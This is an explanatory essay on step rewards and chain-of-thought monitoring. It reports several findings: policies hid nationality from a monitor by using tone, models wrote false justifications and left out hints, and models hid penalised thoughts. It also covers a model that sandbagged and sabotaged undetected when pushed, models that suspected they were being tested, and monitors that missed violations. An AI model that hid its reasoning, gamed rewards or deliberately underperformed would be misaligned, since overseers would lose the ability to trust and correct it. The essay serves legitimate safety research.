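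With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it hardly ever set off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Both summaries are readable, and a person who saw just one could not spot the code. Nationality did not affect the decisions of the policy trained with MONA.

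MONA requires the overseer's approval to be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced that approval with the outcome of letting a frozen model finish the task, the policy again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. Rollout labels also score a step by what happens when a model continues from it, so MONA excludes them. Many of the PRMs that developers built after 2023 use these labels and therefore don't meet the condition this version of the safety argument depends on.

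MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that contains the expected outputs. It also rules out some good ideas. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer who judged it in advance would probably have disapproved. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think more monitoring is the better option. Their evidence comes from two language-model tasks of two steps each and a small grid world, all designed to make cheating possible. For the programming task, they told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

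The experiments measured whether a policy misbehaves in ways its overseer can't see, which the 2023 study had not done. A policy that received feedback on every step still learned to hide its reasons, which is evidence against the usual way of using step rewards.

### What readable reasoning costs

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when it trained R1. The reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language.

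DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1's data. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same with the reward, and accuracy in programming was slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable text.

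In DeepSeek's test, making the reasoning more legible slightly reduced performance, whereas OpenAI had reported that process supervision improved it. The results are compatible, since counting words in the right language has little to do with judging whether a step is correct. But DeepSeek did train a policy and examine the text it wrote, which the 2023 study did not do. Keeping to one language is also a very low standard of legibility, since a chain written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

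Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured legibility more fully in 2024, using GSM8K problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Three of the team had also co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The team found that training a model only for right answers could make its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these highly optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones.

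Their remedy was a game in which a large model, the prover, wrote solutions and a small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether they were correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" role. Each round of sneaky solutions gave the verifier harder training examples.

As training progressed, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only a small model had been checking them. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones. Training for legibility again made the prover less accurate than training for correct answers alone.

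The game used no step labels. The verifier learned from whether whole solutions were correct, so the improvement in legibility came from outcome supervision and from using a verifier that was easy to confuse. Training also produced a model that was good at writing persuasive wrong solutions. Rewarding a model for convincing a verifier improves its reasoning only when something else ensures that the answer is right.

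### Whether the text shows what drove the answer

A solution can be easy to check and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. This may not matter for a mathematics problem, because a reader can verify the argument without knowing how the model produced it, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model is cheating.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought were accurate in April 2025 by adding hints to questions, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts. If a hint changed a model's answer, an accurate chain of thought should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models often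 wrote false justifications for these answers and left out the hint.

Later work suggests that the first test was too strict. In July 2026, according to Exame, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. For example, if a hint suggests answer C and the model then writes a real calculation that leads to C, the text leaves out only the hint that prompted the calculation. The false justifications are harder to excuse on these grounds.

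Models write down some things that a developer would want to know. In November 2026, OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes the company examined from real use of Codex, its programming agent. These suspicions mean that a model's behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

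None of these studies compared a model trained with step rewards to one trained without them. They measured the reasoning of models trained by whatever methods their developers chose, so they cannot show whether process supervision would have made that reasoning more accurate.

### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

OpenAI moved away from giving models feedback on their reasoning soon after arguing for it. In 2024 it declined to train policy compliance or user preferences onto o1's hidden chain of thought, so that it could monitor the chain for signs that, for example, the model was manipulating a user. It acknowledged that this approach assumes the chain of thought is legible and faithful.

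Bowen Baker, a co-author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them while it keeps misbehaving. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the ability to read a model's intentions in its reasoning a fragile opportunity, and urged developers to consider how their training decisions might damage it. Mark Chen, one of the leaders of o1, was a co-author.

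By 2026 this had become a recommended practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 29 September, after its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. Another is to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

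Taken literally, the guideline forbids process supervision of the chain of thought, because a PRM is an automated grader that reads every step. In 2023, OpenAI wanted reasoning that people could inspect and expected to get it by rewarding it. It still wants such reasoning, but now hopes to preserve it by not grading the chain of thought.

The rule still allows feedback on a finished argument. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier would be allowed because it grades the proof without access to the reasoning that led to it. The safety reward model in R1's last training stage would violate the rule because it evaluated the whole response, including the chain of thought.

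The separation is also hard to maintain in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several lapses. In the latest, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. It affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains near the end of its training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier error. Exposure makes the models' reasoning weaker evidence that they aren't hiding anything, though it doesn't prove that they learned to do so.

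### Correct steps and unwanted thoughts

Rewarding correct steps differs from penalising unwanted thoughts in what the grader looks for. The sign of the reward doesn't distinguish them, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a reward for one solution always acts as a penalty on the others.

In the fraction problem discussed earlier, a PRM checks whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from the line before it. The line is part of the solution, and anyone can test it against the rules of algebra without knowing the model's motives. To earn the reward, the policy has to write correct algebra. Suppose instead that the model writes, "The answer is probably a whole number, so I'll guess 14 and invent the working." This sentence is useful because it reveals a plan. If a grader penalises it, the policy can improve its score by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down, and the second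 may well be easier to learn.

The finding in *CoT Monitoring* is about penalizing a model's thoughts. It does not show that rewarding correct mathematical steps has the same effect, so applying it to PRM800K would require another experiment.

The evidence on rewarding correct steps is mixed, and it is more about whether the reasoning is sound than whether it hides anything. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, step feedback reduced wrong steps in short solutions to grade-school problems, but in Palandye and colleagues' tiny model, step rewards alone made valid reasoning rarer. Some policies also learned to write padding, which made their reasoning less legible, although the padding was easy to notice. None of these experiments tested for hidden motives, so they cannot rule out that step rewards produce them.

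In the loan experiment, a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of that reward by accident, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention it before training. The reward for the later decision created the pressure to encode nationality, so keeping a monitor out of training would not have been enough to prevent the hidden signal.

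A third possibility is to reward the connection between the reasoning and the answer, without judging either. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The underlying quantity is mutual information, which for a question $X$, chain $C$ and output $Y$ is

$$I(C;Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Y\mid X,C)}{p(Y\mid X)}\right].$$

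If an output has a probability of 20% given the question alone and 80% given the question and the chain, that example contributes log 4 ≈ 1.39. If the chain is filler, the two probabilities are equal and the example contributes nothing. The method needs neither labels nor a monitor, which the policy could learn to evade.

Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had been degraded, using other researchers' methods, in ways that might occur in practice: one with compressed chains, one trained against a monitor, and one fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in every case. Unsafe responses also became easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, a false justification for an answer predicts the answer just as well as an honest one, so a chain that helps a reader predict what the model will do may still be wrong about why.

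### Newer models are harder to monitor

The measurements have become less reassuring within a year. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to reduce monitorability much on average. Monitorability did fall somewhat on tasks where the models could manage with less reasoning, because their chains of thought became shorter during training.

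The same work noted that a developer can often get similar capability from a large model that thinks briefly or a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computation each time someone uses it, a trade-off the work called a "monitorability tax". By contrast, in 2023 OpenAI had expected the benefits of the safer option to make up for any drawbacks, at least in mathematics.

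OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) argues that this limitation is reassuring because a model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning will find it hard to keep a plan out of the text.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

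OpenAI notes that most of the findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and that in other evaluations Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

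OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes using two indirect measures. One is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, since such a model can do more of its reasoning where a monitor can't read it. The other is how well it can control the content of its chain of thought. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

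If that is right, better labels can't solve one problem with rewarding written steps. A process reward model can judge only what a model writes, but Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument depended on limiting the computation that people can't read, and more capable models do more of it.

The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

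Access to the reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the institute, reported by Exame, the later model GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Nobody has published the number of records or an explanation. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses, or the two closely related models may share blind spots. But other researchers have found cases in which reading the chain of thought exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

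OpenAI now treats monitorability as a condition for building more capable systems. It evaluates monitorability during training and before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To pass the first limit, a developer would have to meet criteria centred on whether people can still monitor its models. The limits would be set partly by how well a model predicts text, an ability that OpenAI had just linked to better unwritten reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce them.
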